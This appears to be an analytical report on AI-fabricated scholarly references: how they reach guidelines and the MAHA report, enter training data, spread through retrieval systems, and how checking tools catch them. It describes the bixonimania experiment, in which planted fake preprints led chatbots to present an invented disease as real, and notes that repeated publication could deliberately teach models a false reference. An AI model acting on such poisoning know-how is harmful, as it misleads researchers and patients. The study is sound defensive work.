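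A false claim could still reach a guideline through secondary quotation. The guideline's writers might take a statement from a real review that relies on a fabricated source, and cite only the review. An automated check of the guideline's references would find nothing wrong, because the review exists.

Awesome Capital's *'Tip of the Iceberg'* (2026), a blog's copy of a report by the medical news site MedPage Today, quotes Topaz as saying that further analysis was finding fabricated references in systematic reviews and clinical guidelines. He described a doctor who looks up the articles cited in a guideline and cannot find them, but he named no guideline and gave no count. Jung and colleagues reviewed 19 records on AI-generated reference errors. They warn that such errors may distort clinical recommendations but cite no recommendation that was affected. The danger to guidelines is plausible,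 but there is no documented case of a named guideline that gave different advice because of a fabricated reference.

Fraudulent papers that do exist have been cited in systematic reviews, clinical guidelines and government policy. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, which found that patents, guidelines and policy documents frequently cite them. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* found that 17 of 299 systematic reviews cited paper-mill articles at least three times. The US government cited one of the 17 in a January 2023 rule that added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attack.

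These cases show that reviewers and officials do not reliably filter out bad sources. But the cases are a poor guide to how often fabricated references get through, because a paper-mill article, unlike a fabricated reference, has text that a reviewer can download and numbers she can copy. A citation in a government rule also doesn't prove that the source changed the officials' decision.

Governments have a more direct problem, since their own staff can put non-existent references into official documents. In June 2026, *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) described five cases of AI-generated text or citations in official or semi-official documents. The clearest example of an affected policy came later, when a federal judge found, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), that the US health department had built its teen pregnancy policy on citations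 that do not exist. The citations reportedly appeared where the law required evidence and the department had none. If that description is accurate, the citations made a policy without evidence appear to meet the legal standard, rather than misleading officials into adopting it.

### The US children's health report

The best-documented case outside journals is the May 2025 report of the "Make America Healthy Again" commission, led by US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The 73-page report examines why American children have so many chronic illnesses and cites more than 500 studies and other sources. Kennedy presented it as "gold-standard" science.

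*The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, an investigation by the Washington news site NOTUS, found that seven of the MAHA report's sources did not appear to exist. The report stated, for example, that 25 to 40 per cent of mild asthma cases involved overprescribed drugs. It cited a paper on oral corticosteroids whose supposed first author, the lung specialist Harold Farber, said he had not written it. The report also cited two other non-existent papers to support its claim that advertising had led to more prescriptions of psychiatric drugs for children. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, also found seven faulty citations, but only four were to papers that don't exist, while the other three misrepresented real ones.

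CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations* reports the *Washington Post*'s finding that AI appeared to have generated several of the report's citations. The White House called the errors "formatting issues" and promised an update, according to PBS's *MAHA report with non-existent sources had 'formatting issues,' White House says* (2025). A health department spokesperson told NOTUS that the substance of the report remained the same.

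Within about a day, officials had replaced all seven non-existent references and edited or replaced others, changing at least 18 in total. In a second article, NOTUS compared the versions and asked some of the newly cited scientists what they thought.

| Subject | Original reference | Replacement or correction | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overprescribing for asthma | Non-existent paper credited to Farber | A real study by Farber of one insurance programme in Texas | Farber says it can't describe the whole country |
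| Therapy compared with drugs for children | Real review that did not study therapy | Real overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers | Cuijpers says it covers adults only |
| Decline of school breaks and physical education since the 1970s | Wrong title, journal and year | Correct details of a study of classroom behaviour | No, the study compares children with and without daily breaks |

The new version replaced the asthma figure of 25 to 40 per cent with a more cautious reference to "evidence of overprescription". The other conclusions that NOTUS examined did not change. Officials had noted some earlier corrections in the text, but they deleted those notes and stopped marking changes, so a reader of the later version would not learn that the sources had changed.

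In at least the asthma case, officials turned a non-existent reference into a quotation error. The new reference would pass any check that the source exists, so the update made the weakness harder to find. The speed of the replacement suggests that some of the references were never the basis for the conclusions. If a study had led the commission to a conclusion, learning that the study didn't exist should have made the commission reconsider.

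The damage to the report's credibility is easier to show than any effect on policy. Georges Benjamin, who heads the American Public Health Association, said that nobody could use it for policymaking because "you can't believe what's in it". The seven non-existent references made up less than 1.5 per cent of the report's sources, but he dismissed the whole document. Neither NOTUS article traces a government decision to any of these references.

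### Who gets credit for papers that nobody wrote

Most fabricated references name authors, and some of those authors are real. Zhao and colleagues took the names in unmatched arXiv references and looked for researchers with the same names who had published on similar subjects. Authors named in fabricated references were 22.2 per cent less likely to match a real researcher than those named in real references from the same field and month, so models make up authors as well as papers.

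When the names in fabricated references belonged to real researchers, these researchers had on average published 68.8 per cent more papers and received 58.3 per cent more citations than those named in real references. One would expect this from a program that picks likely names, since the names of productive researchers appear more often in its training text.

Fabricated references also named men more often. The share of male names was 6.4 percentage points (7.6 per cent) higher, which implies a rise from about 84 to 91 per cent. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The difference may partly reflect the preference for prominent authors, if more of them are men in the fields that arXiv covers. Fabricated references also listed smaller teams, and the tendency in many fields to list the senior author last was 12 percentage points weaker in them.

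The direct effect on citation counts is small. The 68.8 per cent figure describes which researchers the models name, not how many more citations those researchers gain. Fabricated references made up about 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv in August 2025. If they were distributed like real ones, about four of every 1,000 citations a researcher receives in a year would be to papers that don't exist. A prominent researcher would get somewhat more and an unknown one fewer. Indexes that leave out unmatched references don't count many of these citations.

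The h-index is even harder to distort. A researcher has an h-index of 30 if 30 of her papers have at least 30 citations each, so a non-existent paper cited once or twice would not raise her score. An exception is the non-existent article attributed to Ben Williamson, which has 43 citations in Google Scholar. It could raise the h-index of an author whose score is below 43 if the author's profile included it.

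The researchers who lose credit are harder to identify. When a fabricated reference replaces a real paper that would have supported the claim, the real paper's authors miss a citation, and a few citations matter more to an early-career researcher than to a famous professor. Models probably shift far more credit through the real papers they recommend, because these outnumber the fabricated ones and every index counts them. Zhao and colleagues could not see which real references a chatbot had suggested, so the size of this shift remains unknown.

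## Fabricated references in training data

Developers train language models partly on published papers, so a fabricated reference can reach later models as well as later authors. Zhao and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which "tomorrow's models will learn today's hallucinations", but they did not test it. The loop would work like this:

1. A model invents a reference.
2. An author prints it in a paper.
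3. A developer trains a new model on text that includes the paper.
4. The new model gives the same reference to another author.

Experiments and audits have shown that the first two steps happen. The third depends on how developers clean the papers they collect, and the fourth depends on how easily a model learns something that appears only a few times in its training data.

### What developers do with reference lists

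*Olmo 3* (2025) describes in detail how the Allen Institute for AI prepared the training text for an open model. Academic PDFs make up 13.6 per cent of the text in the main stage of training. The developers collected 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites and paper repositories, and used about 84 million. They removed near-duplicates, spam, non-English documents, and documents that contained private information or consisted largely of tables or numbers. None of the steps they list checks whether references exist or removes reference lists, so a fabricated reference in one of the remaining files would probably have stayed in the training text.

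The collection ends in December 2024, a few months after fabricated references began to rise steeply. A separate set of arXiv papers ends in April 2023. So Olmo 3 could have learned from only a small part of the fabricated references now in print.

*K2-V2* (2025) describes another open model, trained on arXiv, PubMed Central and two other collections of papers. Its developers filtered the papers by text features such as language and length.

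Other developers delete the reference lists. *LLaMA* (2023) removed them from the arXiv papers used to train Meta's first Llama model, and *RedPajama* (2024), an open re-creation of that model's training data, did the same. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) instructs the model that cleans its text to delete every reference list.

Deleting a paper's reference list from training data leaves in the claims that the references supported. *Data Darwinism Part I* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a large scientific training set from books and papers, including papers from PubMed Central and arXiv. In one of its examples, a model deletes the reference section of a scanned mathematics text but keeps citation markers such as "[DGM]" in the sentences. If a paper with a fabricated reference went through the same process, a model trained on the resulting text would learn the unsupported claim along with a marker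 suggesting that the claim had a source.

Niimi points out that full lists of authors seldom appear outside reference lists, so a developer who deletes every reference list also deletes much of the text from which a model could learn real co-authors. Deleting the lists from arXiv papers also does not keep out every fabricated reference, because those papers made up only 2.5 per cent of the first Llama model's training text, and the web pages in the rest could contain reference lists too.

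Some developers select papers by quality without assessing their references. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) uses a language model to score papers from 1 to 10 and, for one stage of training, discards those below 8. The criteria include technical soundness, evidence and clarity, but not whether the cited works exist. The cleaning process removes the references, so the scoring model could hardly check them.

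Retracting an affected paper may not help once a model has been trained on it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 prominent retracted articles. In 82 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model, they wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. A quiet correction to one entry in a reference list leaves much less for a model to learn from than a well-publicised retraction.

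### Do models repeat published fabrications?

The 26-model study by Topaz and colleagues includes the most direct test of the fourth step. The researchers removed a reference from each of 69 passages, and in 50 of these, their audit had flagged the removed reference as fabricated. A model that had learned the published fabrication should have been especially likely to produce it here, because the surrounding text was the same.

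When the models fabricated a reference, it was usually a new one rather than a copy of a published fabrication. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between their titles and the published fabricated ones was 0.34. Different titles on the same subject share many words and letter sequences, so a score that low is no sign of copying. When the team searched databases for a title, it required a similarity of at least 0.90 to consider a match. The identifiers matched in only 0.1 per cent of cases.

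This is good evidence that most of the fabricated references models produce today are not repeats of published ones. If repetition were common, the models should have reproduced published fabrications when given the passages in which those fabrications had appeared. Topaz and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with models inventing each reference afresh.

The test is weaker evidence about the future, because many of the models could not have learned these references. The fabrications came from papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and such references became much more common from mid-2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out in March 2023, before nearly all of those papers. Even a recent model may have older training text than its release date suggests. GPT-4.1, which Niimi tested in 2025, had a training cut-off of June 2024. An average over 26 models could therefore hide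 some repetition by the newest ones. For each model, a better test would count only references from papers published before its training cut-off.

Most fabricated references also appear in only one or two papers, and models often fail to recall real references that are equally rare. The study's other 19 passages, from which the researchers removed real references, could provide a comparison. If the models seldom named those exact references, their failure to repeat the fabricated ones would be much less informative.

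### How often a reference must appear

Niimi's study of GPT-4.1 gives a rough idea of how common a reference has to be before a model can recall it. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the similarity between the model's references and the real entries:

similarity = σ(0.523 ln C − 2.360)

C is the number of citations the real paper has in Google Scholar, and σ again converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The curve reaches its halfway point when the expression in brackets is zero, which is when ln C is 4.51, or at about 90 citations. Below that, the model mostly pieced entries together from likely parts. Above it, recall became more accurate as citations increased, and entries were nearly perfect at around 1,200 citations.

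By this standard, most fabricated references are far too rare for a model to learn. In the *GhostCite* audit, each invalid title appeared about once or twice on average. Even the fabricated article attributed to Ben Williamson, with 43 citations, is below the halfway point. The made-up Van der Geer article from Elsevier's template had 1,180 citations by 2020, so a model might well recite it.

The thresholds are approximate because they come from 100 references in computer science, and Niimi counted the citations in October 2025, more than a year after the model's cut-off. A citation count also only approximates how often a reference appears in the training text. A controlled experiment would be more reliable. Researchers could add made-up references to a small model's training text, some once and others hundreds of times, and see which ones the model learned.

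Rarity protects models from false references only when those references spread by accident. Someone who wanted models to learn a false reference could publish it many times, and the usual text-quality filters do not check for that.

One fabricated reference may already have passed from a preprint into a model's training data and then into a new paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified the 100 hallucinated references that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS papers. One cited a non-existent 2022 conference paper, "Neuralrgb-d: Neural representations for depth estimation and scene mapping". The same entry had appeared in the first version of a December 2024 preprint about endoscopy and was later corrected there. Ansari infers that a model learned the reference from the preprint and calls this "contamination inheritance".

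The match has simpler explanations. The NeurIPS authors could have copied the entry from the preprint, or their chatbot could have found it by searching the web. Two chatbots could also have produced the same likely combination of words and names. For the entry to have come from training data, a developer would have had to collect the preprint, train a model on it and release the model in only five months, between the preprint's appearance and the NeurIPS submission deadline in May 2025.

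### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

There is better evidence that models have learned a nonsense phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy", from printed papers. No such technique exists. Retraction Watch (2025) found nearly two dozen articles that mentioned it or a "vegetative electron microscope". Elsevier, which had published one of them, first defended the wording and later issued a correction.

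Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two accidents. Software digitising two papers from the 1950s read across the columns and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

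The researchers tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently continued with "vegetative electron microscopy", but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one snippet, GPT-3.5 assigned the phrase 2.2 times the probability of the next alternative. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues then compared what developers had disclosed about each model's training text, and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. They could not confirm this, because OpenAI and many other developers do not publish exactly what data they use.

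The completions are strong evidence that the later models had learned the phrase, but weaker evidence of when it entered the training data. GPT-3 is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so GPT-2 may have been trained on the same text without learning the phrase.

It is also unclear how many of the published papers got the phrase from a model. In Retraction Watch's *Iraqi physicist fired by ministry over massive publishing scam*, Alexander Magazinov, who investigates fraudulent papers, suggests that a model learned the phrase from a 1959 article and that fraudsters then plagiarised the model's text. But the two Iranian papers appeared before GPT-3 came out in 2020, so the translation error better explains their use of the phrase, and later authors could have copied it from them.

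The case suggests that rarity offers less protection than Niimi's thresholds imply. When GPT-3 came out, only a few known papers contained the phrase, although other copies may have been on the web. But a model had to learn only one wrong word before the familiar "electron microscopy", and the researchers prompted it with the original context, whereas repeating a fabricated reference would mean reproducing a whole title and several names.

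Fabricated references would also be harder to filter out. A developer can remove text that contains "vegetative electron microscopy", although Snoswell and colleagues note that this would also remove articles that explain the error. Fabricated references have no wording in common, so a developer would have to look up every reference in the training text.

### What happens when models learn from other models

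In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models deteriorate when each generation trains on the output of the one before, an effect researchers call model collapse. This is the best-known research on this kind of loop, but it concerns a broader problem than references.

A simple example shows why it happens. Suppose we estimate the mean and variance (a measure of spread) of a bell curve from 100 measurements, discard them, draw 100 new values from the estimated curve, and repeat. The measurements lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the variance estimated from n of them is, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the true variance. With 100 measurements, the variance shrinks by an average of 1 per cent per generation and halves after about 69 generations. The rare values at the edges disappear first. *Future of AI Models* (2025) describes the same effect in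 AI-generated data, which contain too many common items and too few rare ones. In references, this would mean more famous papers and fewer obscure ones.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the damage stays limited if developers keep the original data and add the new data to it. They proved this for a form of linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) explains that the error grows steadily with each generation if new data replace the old, but stays below a fixed limit if the data accumulate.

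Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied the bell curve when developers keep all earlier data and cannot tell real from generated values. If the process starts with 100 real measurements, the expected variance never falls below 98 per cent of the true value, however much generated data follows. The estimates also converge on the truth if the following sum grows without limit:

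Σ (real share of each new batch) × (batch's share of all data so far)

If all batches are the same size, the second factor shrinks roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. That series has no finite sum, so any fixed share of real data, even one per cent, is enough for convergence. But convergence is very slow when most of each batch is generated.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that mixing in real data does not generally prevent the damage unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. The two results probably differ because the generated data in Turgeman and Tirer's model improve as the estimates improve, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* considers generated data of fixed quality, whose errors remain.

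Neither result is much help in judging the effect of a small share of false references, because both concern how well a model captures the overall pattern of its data, not whether it learns a particular falsehood. More than 99 per cent of the references in PubMed Central are to real works, and decades of older papers remain available, so false references alone are very unlikely to cause model collapse. But like the errors in *Strong Model Collapse*, fabricated references do not improve when models do. Keeping the old data, which protects against collapse, also keeps every fabricated reference already in it.

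A rough calculation shows how much the loop could add. Suppose a model invents a reference with probability h, and otherwise repeats one from its training text, where a share f of references are false. Its total rate of false references is

h + (1 − h)f

For f, take the 0.27 per cent that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025.

| References the model invents | False references it repeats | Repeated for every 100 invented |
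|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24% | 2 |
| 1% | 0.27% | 27 |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 270 |

The lowest fabrication rate in the 26-model study was about 10 per cent, so at present the loop would add only about two false references for every 100 a model invents. If later models almost stopped inventing references, most of the remaining false ones could be repeats. The calculation probably overstates the effect, because older papers lower the share of false references in the training data and models recall common references much better than rare ones. Repetition is therefore likely to become a serious problem only for fabricated references that many authors copy.

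## AI systems that search the literature

A language model rarely learns a reference that appears only once or twice in its training text. A system that searches for documents before answering needs only one copy, as long as the search finds it. Retrieval should therefore reduce the number of references a model invents, but it also creates a new way for false references and false papers already online to enter its answers.

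### From question to reference

OpenScholar is a useful example because its developers, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), have published each step. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) described the system in the preprint *OpenScholar*, and Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced that *Nature* had accepted the paper.

OpenScholar's developers collected 45 million open-access papers and split them into 250-word passages. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. When a researcher asks a question, OpenScholar converts it the same way and retrieves the 100 passages whose lists are closest to the question's. A model also turns the question into keywords for Semantic Scholar, which supplies the ten most cited papers for each keyword. A web search of academic sites adds ten more results.

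A second model then scores each passage's relevance to the question. OpenScholar combines this score with the paper's citation count, keeps at most three passages per paper, and passes the best passages (ten if the question requires several papers) to the model that writes the answer. The writing model drafts an answer with numbered citations to the passages, comments on the draft, searches again if a comment identifies a gap, and revises. Finally, it checks that every statement that needs a source has one.

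Other search systems follow roughly the same steps, and something can go wrong at each of them:

| Step | How a fabricated reference or a false paper can enter |
|---|---|
| Query | The model searches for a title it has made up and finds an entry with similar wording |
| Index | The collection contains a false paper, or an entry for a work that nobody wrote |
| Ranking | Citations from other papers move a false work up the list |
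| Reading | The system opens a real paper and takes over a fabricated reference from it |
| Writing | The model adds a reference from memory, or changes a real one while copying it |

### How far retrieval reduces fabrication

Asai and colleagues asked models without retrieval to answer research questions and list the papers they cited, then checked whether the titles existed. For GPT-4o, 78.7 per cent of the titles in computer science and 94.8 per cent in biomedicine did not exist. For the smallest Llama model they tested, the figures were 92.1 and 97.6 per cent. OpenScholar, which uses a further-trained version of the same Llama model, cited only real papers in both fields.

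This result follows largely from the design. OpenScholar's writing model cites passages only by number, and the system has already linked each passage to a paper in its collection. The model may choose the wrong passage, but it does not have to write a title or an author. A chatbot that searches the web and then writes out the references itself lacks this safeguard, which may be why *GhostCite* found no consistent difference when it allowed some models to search online.

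The largest tests of chatbots and research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, have examined web links rather than references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested two research agents and eight search-enabled models on 100 research questions. The researchers classed a failed link as dead if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had a saved copy of the page, and as invented if it did not. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to conversations donated by 613 chatbot users.

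| System | Links per answer | No trace of the page | Page existed but has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight search-enabled models | 3 to 24 | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 41 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Google's research agent | 113 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| ChatGPT, donated conversations | 4 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Claude, donated conversations | 3.5 | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Together, the two research agents invented 10.7 per cent of their links, more than twice the rate of the ordinary search models. This does not show that research agents in general invent more, because Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the links and OpenAI's did better than the average search model. A long report can still contain many bad links, since Google's agent produced about 15 untraceable ones per question.

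The figures for invented links are probably too high. The first study counted most server errors and timeouts as failed links. But when the researchers opened 600 similarly unclear links in a real browser, 89 per cent were live or merely blocked automated visits. Amani and colleagues counted a link as failed only if the website explicitly reported the page as missing, which may partly explain their lower rates.

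Their data also show a weakness in the method. Of the links that ChatGPT's own search had returned, 2.0 per cent were missing from the archive, compared with 1.0 per cent of the links that ChatGPT had added without finding them in a search. A search engine is unlikely to return a page that never existed, so most of the missing search results were probably real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them. The method therefore can't distinguish an invention rate of one or two per cent from zero. A broken link also doesn't prove that the cited paper doesn't exist, because a model can give the wrong address for a real work.

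*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with web search switched on, could give complete references for 931 real papers from the title and first author. The models got 50.9 per cent of the references entirely correct. Most of the errors were missing or partly correct details, and the models made up 1.8 per cent of the details. They gave every author's surname correctly in 79.6 per cent of the references. The models tested by Topaz and colleagues, which had no web search, got only about half the author lists right even when the paper and its identifier were real, but they also had to find a suitable paper themselves.

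The models got 92.7 per cent of details right for famous papers, but only 65.0 per cent for papers from 2025 and 2026. The study takes this as a sign that models still rely on memory when they can search. That is probably part of the explanation, but GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers also fell from 59.7 per cent for 2025 papers to 34.6 per cent for 2026 papers. Its training data are most reliable up to October 2024, so it is unlikely to have memorised either group. This second drop probably occurred because search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers well.

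### Real sources that do not support the claim

Retrieval can ensure that a source exists without ensuring that it supports the sentence citing it. Asai and colleagues measured support with two quantities. Recall, R, is the share of statements needing a source whose citations support them. Precision, P, is the share of citations that support their statement and are necessary to it. They combined the two into a single score:

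F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The smaller version of OpenScholar scored 0.48 on computer science questions and between 0.43 and 0.57 on the other question sets that required several papers. If precision and recall were both 0.48, more than half of the statements would lack adequate support. Asai and colleagues warn that the measure may be too strict, because it treats a sentence as unsupported even when a citation in the next sentence covers it. The computer science score fell to 0.28 without the model that ranks passages, so support depends heavily on which passages the writing model receives.

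Amani and colleagues split chatbot answers into individual claims and compared each with the text of the web pages. Only 30 to 46 per cent of claims were supported by the citation right after them. Another citation in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 per cent of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. At least 15 to 20 per cent had no support in any of the pages. Those claims may still be true, but they scored lower for factual accuracy. In the ChatGPT conversations they averaged 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. A language model assigned the scores, so the difference is more informative than the exact values.

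Research agents create more opportunities for this kind of error because they divide the work. In the agent examined in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), one component plans the report and several others search and write one-page notes. The component that writes the report can draw on the plan, the notes and a list of verified web addresses. A sentence in the report may paraphrase a note that already simplifies its source, or rely only on a title in the list. Each note also has its own source numbering, so source 3 in one note may differ from source 3 in another.

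### Why fabricated references kept rising in 2025

Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of fabricated references was still rising when their data ended in August 2025, with no sign of levelling off, despite the spread of search tools that might be expected to reduce fabrication. They suspect that these tools contributed to the rise.

The published rate depends on three quantities:

published rate = a × f × m

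Search lowers the fabricated share of the references that AI supplies, but the share of references that authors take from AI can rise faster. Suppose the share taken from AI grows from 1 to 8 per cent, while the fabricated share of those falls from 40 to 10 per cent. Fabricated references then double from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of all references, before authors and editors remove any. Working links might also make authors less inclined to check the rest of the list, so that they remove fewer fabricated references.

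Many authors may also have used chatbots that could search the web but didn't. ChatGPT searched in only 6 per cent of the exchanges that Amani and colleagues collected, although the share grew over time. When they gave the same 1,000 requests to newer models, GPT-5.3 searched the web in response to 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 825. An author who asks for sources may therefore get references from the model's memory without realising it.

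Publication delays explain little of the rise in fabricated references in preprints, so wider use of AI, often without a search, seems the most likely explanation. Search tools could be responsible only if they produced more fabricated references than the chatbots they replaced, or led many more authors to ask for references. The tests of retrieval make the first unlikely. The second is plausible, but searching in the ChatGPT conversations increased steadily, with no reported jump in mid-2024, when fabricated references began their steepest rise.

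### The invented eye disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes and discoloured eyelids. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that she had the idea while teaching students where language models get their training data. She wanted a clear example of how information passes through these models.

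The team published two blog posts and two preprints about the disease, which contained many signs that it was false. Doctors use "mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eye diseases. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. The papers credited funding to the Galactic Triad and thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise. At least one stated that "this entire paper is made up".

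Chatbots were nevertheless presenting bixonimania as a real disease in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some users had asked about bixonimania by name, while others had asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

The dates suggest that the chatbots found the disease through web search. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first preprint on 26 April, so developers had almost no time to train a model on either and release it before the chatbots gave their April answers. Those answers probably drew more on the blog posts than on the preprints. Osmanovic Thunström said she had not expected AI systems to take preprints so seriously, but these early answers are weak evidence that they did.

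An invented name also makes the test easier to fail, because a search for "bixonimania" returns only the planted pages, whereas a false claim about a real disease would appear alongside genuine sources. Answers to questions about symptoms are therefore stronger evidence than answers to questions that used the name. The published accounts don't include the number of questions the team asked, so the experiment shows that chatbots can repeat a planted falsehood but not how often they do.

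The disease also reached the medical journal *Cureus*, where three dermatologists in India cited one of the preprints in a study of dark skin around the eyes. The journal retracted the study on 30 March 2026. Its notice, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Retraction* (2026), attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagreed. It does not say how the dermatologists found the preprint. They may have got it from a chatbot, or come across it in an ordinary search and cited it without reading it closely.

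The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary fabricated references, because bixonimania had papers that a system could find and summarise. A typical fabricated reference has no text to read, so a search can find only its title and the sentences that cite it. The Zenodo papers by invented scientists are more like the bixonimania papers, since they have files and working identifiers. But fabricated references and fake papers can both spread through papers that cite them. Before the retraction, a system could have found bixonimania in the *Cureus* study without opening the preprint and seeing its warnings.

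### Retracted papers

Retracted papers pose a similar problem because their text usually remains available. In Thelwall's test, models without web access usually failed to recognise that articles had been retracted. A search tool could do better by finding the retraction notice, but only if it looks for one and its index is up to date.

A system designed like OpenScholar could miss a retraction. OpenScholar's main tests used a collection of papers that ended in January 2023, so the stored copies could not reflect later retractions. Each passage comes with the paper's title but not its first page or the publisher's notices. Unless the publisher had added "retracted" to the title before the developers collected the paper, the passage would look like any other. Ranking by citation count could add to the problem, since a well-known paper keeps the citations it received before its retraction.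 A system could avoid much of this by checking each paper's current status just before citing it.

### Checks for a search agent

An agent can cite a paper that does not exist without inventing anything itself. This can happen when, for example, a researcher asks for evidence that data systems have changed how schools are governed, and the agent searches an index that includes citation-only entries.

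1. The search returns "Education Governance and Datafication", the article that Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva did not write. The title matches the question closely, and the 43 citations move it up the list.
2. The agent tries to open the article, but the entry has no link.
3. It opens one of the citing papers instead and finds a sentence saying that software companies now influence school policy, with the non-existent article as its source.
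4. It writes the claim in its report and cites Williamson and Piattoeva.

Looking up the title would not catch the error, because the title is in the index. A better check is for the agent to find a supporting sentence in the cited work and compare the title and authors on that document with the reference. In this case the supporting sentence would come from a paper with a different title and authors, so the reference would fail. The agent could then cite the paper it had read or tell the researcher that it could not find the original. This check would block some real works, such as print-only books, so the agent should list works whose text it cannot get for a person to check, rather than call them fabricated.

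*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a system that works in a similar way on a research group's own collection of papers. The component that reads a paper must supply a supporting sentence or give no answer. After each answer, a separate program checks the references and attaches a warning if it can't verify one. When the researchers tested the system with 300 fabricated references, it never presented one as a paper in the collection. That result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent.

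The researchers also removed the source papers for questions that the system had answered correctly. The system then declined to answer about nine in ten of these questions with two of the models they tried, and eight in ten with a third. Two earlier attempts to make it decline by instructing the model had failed, so the researchers built the restriction into the program.

Simpler checks help with links and bibliographic details. The study of research agents also gave three models a tool for testing their links as they wrote. The share of failing links fell from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that it had already rejected. In the BibTeX study, a program used the paper's identifier to fetch the official record, and the model then revised its entry. This raised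 the share of entirely correct entries from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent. The revision worked better as a separate step after the search than when the model searched and revised at the same time.

None of these checks would have caught the bixonimania preprints. They existed, their identifiers worked, and they contained sentences supporting every claim the chatbots made. To reject them, a system would have had to read the rest of the text, including the thanks to the crew of the Enterprise, or notice that no independent source described the disease.

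## Checking tools, journal rules and corrections

Editors can use software to check a paper's reference list before publication. Most of these programs extract the references, look each one up in several databases, compare the details and pass doubtful ones to a person to check.

### How a reference checker works

CiteVerifier, the program used in *GhostCite*, first splits each reference in a PDF into authors, title, venue and year. It then searches its own record of earlier results, the computer science catalogue DBLP, Google Scholar and finally the web, stopping as soon as it finds a match. If every search fails, a language model extracts the details again, in case the first attempt garbled the title, and CiteVerifier repeats the searches.

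To compare two titles, CiteVerifier counts the single-character changes that would turn one into the other. A common way to convert this count into a score is

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (length of the longer title)

"Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift" is a much-copied wrong title for "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Turning one into the other takes about 33 character changes, and the longer title has about 77 characters, so the similarity score is roughly 0.57. CiteVerifier flags the reference because it requires a score above 0.9. A person then has to work out that the paper exists and only its title is wrong.

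Checking tools flag many references because the text was misread. About 0.4 per cent of the references in published papers scored 0.9 or less, which would be nearly 9,000 of the 2.2 million in the audit. Removing extraction errors left 2,530, which the researchers checked by hand.

A checker can also miss invented references. The team examined 400 references that passed and found nothing wrong, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.75 per cent, or some 16,000 references. CiteVerifier compares only titles, so it accepts a real title with invented authors.

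### Error rates in tests

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents 2,526 references for testing checking tools. Of these, 1,036 are real, mostly from machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The rest have known faults, such as a DOI that leads nowhere, authors taken from another paper, or a work that doesn't exist. The researchers made most of the faulty references by altering real ones.

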